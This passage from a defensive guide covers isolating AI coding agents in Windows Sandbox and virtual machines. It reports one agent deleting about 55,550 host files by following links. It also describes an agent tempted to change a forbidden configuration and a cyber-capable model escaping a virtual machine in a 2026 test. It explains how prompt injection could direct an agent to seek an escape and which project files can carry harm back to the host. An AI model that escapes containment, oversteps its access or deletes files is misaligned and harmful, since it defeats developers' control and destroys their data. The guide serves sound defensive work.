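The isolation protects the host's files from deletion by the agent, except in a writable mapped folder, where Windows deletes them from the host's disk. If the agent works in a separate clone, a deletion can destroy only work that the developer has not yet fetched, so it helps to fetch after each finished step.

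Links inside a mapped folder need a check. In the accident that cost one developer about 55,550 files, the agent followed pointers from a copy to the originals. On a guest's own disk, those pointers would have led nowhere, since the guest has no such folders. Microsoft's configuration reference doesn't cover links in a mapped folder, so it is safer to find them before sharing it:

`Get-ChildItem C:\agent\invoices -Recurse -Force -Attributes ReparsePoint`

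A fresh clone will normally contain none. A folder that someone copied by hand may.

A virtual machine does not protect data on other computers. An agent that has the password for an online database can empty a table from inside the virtual machine as easily as from the host. Using a test database or a read-only account guards against this.

### Stolen secrets

Code in the guest can't open the developer's `.ssh` folder or read the browser's memory on the host. For anyone who installs unfamiliar packages, this is the main benefit of a separate system.

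Isolation doesn't protect secrets that the developer brings into the guest. These include the agent's sign-in, a token for the repository, and old secrets in the Git history, which are easy to forget. Git keeps every version of every committed file, so a password that a colleague committed three years ago and removed the next day is still in the history, and the guest receives it with the clone. The developer should replace the password, since everyone with a copy of the repository already has it.

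Write access to a folder of keys can be worse than read access. In Microsoft's example, a container with an administrator account can mount the host's `.ssh` folder and add a public key to it. The owner of the matching private key could then log in to the host, if it accepts SSH connections. Deleting the container would not remove the key.

A token that expires after an hour limits the damage from theft much better than one that lasts a year. But malware can use a stolen token within seconds, so the token's permissions matter more than its lifetime. Docker's proxy prevents the theft by adding the credential outside the virtual machine.

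### An open network connection

A separate kernel does not stop a program in the guest from sending any data it can read over a network connection that the developer has left open. If the source code of `invoices` compresses to 5 MB, a malicious package could upload all of it in two seconds at 20 megabits per second, and closing the sandbox afterwards would not undo the leak.

For a public project that may not matter. For a company's private code, the developer should either keep the agent on the host and turn off the guest's network, or use a product that filters outgoing connections by destination, as Docker Sandboxes does. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure Container Apps Sandboxes runs untrusted agent code in microVMs and uses a proxy to block outgoing connections by default.

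Even with the network off, a program in the guest can write a secret into a project file. If nobody notices, the developer will publish it with the next push.

### Project files that run later on the host

An agent's work must leave the guest to be useful, and harmful code may leave with it. A malicious package or a misled agent can change a project file in the guest, and the developer may later run that file on the host with full permissions. The hypervisor does not stop this, because the developer asked for the files.

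Some of these files run without anyone starting the application:

| File in the project | When it can take effect on the host | Does it appear in a Git diff? |
|---|---|---|
| `.git\hooks` and `.git\config` | When the developer uses Git in the agent's clone | No |
| `package.json` | During `npm install` or `npm test` | Yes |
| `package-lock.json` | When npm downloads the packages it lists | Yes, but few people read it |
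| `.vscode\tasks.json` | When VS Code opens a trusted folder and automatic tasks are on | Yes, if Git tracks it |
| `node_modules` | During any build or test that uses it | Normally not |
| `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` | When an agent on the host reads its instructions | Yes, if Git tracks it |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. Git hooks are scripts that Git starts at certain moments, such as before a commit, and the configuration file can also name programs for Git to start. A developer who opens a terminal in `C:\agent\invoices` on the host and runs an ordinary Git command could set one of them off. Fetching the branch from the original checkout transfers the commits without the hooks or the configuration. The developer can then review the changes there:

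```powershell
cd C:\src\invoices
git fetch C:\agent\invoices rounding-fix
git diff --stat main...FETCH_HEAD
git diff main...FETCH_HEAD
```

The third line lists the changed files, which is often enough to show that something needs checking. A fix for a rounding error should touch the code that calculates totals and perhaps a test. If it also changes `package-lock.json` or adds a VS Code task, the developer should find out why before running anything. Changes under `.github\workflows` need the same check, because GitHub may run those files on its own servers after a push, sometimes with access to the project's secrets.

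Review works well for a change of 50 lines but badly for one of 5,000. Nobody can usefully read a compiled program or a compressed JavaScript bundle, so the agent should leave such files out and the developer should rebuild them from the reviewed source. Even in short, readable code, a reviewer may miss a carefully hidden flaw.

The developer should not run code from the guest's `node_modules` folder on the host either. Reinstalling the packages on the host removes any changes made to them in the guest, but it also runs their installation scripts on the host. `npm ci --ignore-scripts` skips those scripts, but some packages need them, and the packages' code will still run when the application starts. Continuing to build and test in a guest is safer, preferably with a new guest for the final test.

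The virtual machine protects the laptop while the agent works, but the code eventually has to run outside the guest, perhaps on the company's server or a customer's computer. Anyone who runs it there relies on code review for protection.

### Settings matter as much as the hypervisor

An attacker could cause all of this harm without exploiting a flaw in Hyper-V, because the user opens most of the routes out of the guest. In its description of container isolation, Microsoft lists several ways to pierce the boundary, including shared folders, network ports, host devices and named pipes (channels that Windows programs use to communicate), and stresses that the user must deliberately request each one. For instance, sharing the pipe that controls Docker on the host could give a program in the container the same power as an agent with unrestricted use of `docker`.

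Windows Sandbox is less strict, because it shares the network and the clipboard by default when opened from the Start menu. In its overview of Windows Sandbox, Microsoft recommends turning off the network and mapping the folder as read-only when working with untrusted files.

Tenable's *Ensure 'Allow mapping folders into Windows Sandbox' is set to 'Disabled'*, from the stricter level of a security benchmark, recommends that companies go further and forbid mapped folders altogether. Combined with the benchmark's rule against networking, this would rule out running an agent inside the guest unless a company made an exception for its developers. Rules this strict suit computers on which people occasionally open suspicious attachments.

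An agent's work usually requires something in between. *Microsoft Execution Containers* describes an agent that has to update a website. It needs to write to the site's repository and may need to read the production server's configuration, but it must not change the configuration, even if it decides that would be the quickest way to finish. In Windows Sandbox, one writable and one read-only mapped folder would enforce this. But if the configuration contains a password and the network is on, the agent could still leak the password. The developer can prevent this by replacing the password with a dummy value in the guest's copy.

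A tool can also generate policies that allow too much access. In June 2026, Microsoft acknowledged in its instructions for MXC that the kit had done this in some known cases. A program could then reach more than the developer intended while staying within its policy. Microsoft planned to correct this before general release. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that Microsoft will soon let administrators manage MXC's process containers on company computers through Intune, its device-management service.

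### Can an agent break out of the virtual machine?

The hypervisor itself has held so far, but its security has become less certain as models have improved at finding software flaws. In June 2026, Microsoft said research shows language models developing the ability to escape sandboxes, and used this to argue for microVMs.

A microVM's system image is small, so a computer can run more microVMs than full virtual machines at once. Microsoft hopes microVMs will keep the low overhead of process isolation while using a hypervisor to make escape harder.

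A hypervisor makes escape harder but not impossible. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) describes an August 2026 security test in which an off-the-shelf virtual machine was not enough to contain a cyber-capable model.

The result doesn't show that a model can escape from Windows Sandbox. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the virtual machine in the test used QEMU and KVM, the usual virtualization software on Linux, which is separate from Hyper-V. Hyper-V could still be vulnerable to the same kind of model. Researchers have found flaws in it before that let a guest attack its host, and Microsoft offers $250,000 for another, presumably because it thinks some remain. The size of the reward suggests that such flaws are hard for people to find, but it is weaker evidence of how hard they would be for a capable model to find in a few days of automated searching.

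For ordinary coding agents, the conditions of the test matter more than which hypervisor it used. The model had special skill in computer security, and the tester had asked it to escape. An agent fixing a rounding error has no reason to attack the virtual machine, and its likely mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, wouldn't come close to breaching it. Most malicious packages look for keys and send them out, which doesn't require an escape.

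An attacker once had to supply a working escape, but could now use prompt injection to tell the agent to look for one. For that to work, the agent would have to follow the instruction, get past the model vendor's safeguards and be capable enough to find an escape. This seems unlikely in a normal session today, but it will become easier if everyday models gain the skills of specialised ones.

The precautions take little effort in everyday work. The host should have Microsoft's latest security updates installed before the agent starts. Turning off graphics sharing, sound and the network removes code that a guest could attack. With those settings, a disposable virtual machine remains a sensible place for an agent that installs unfamiliar packages.

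Someone who deliberately runs a cyber-capable model, for example to search a program for security flaws, should not rely on a virtual machine on their everyday laptop. A separate computer with no personal files or company sign-ins is safer, if it is also on a separate network. A rented cloud machine can serve the same purpose. For example, Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a disposable cloud PC.
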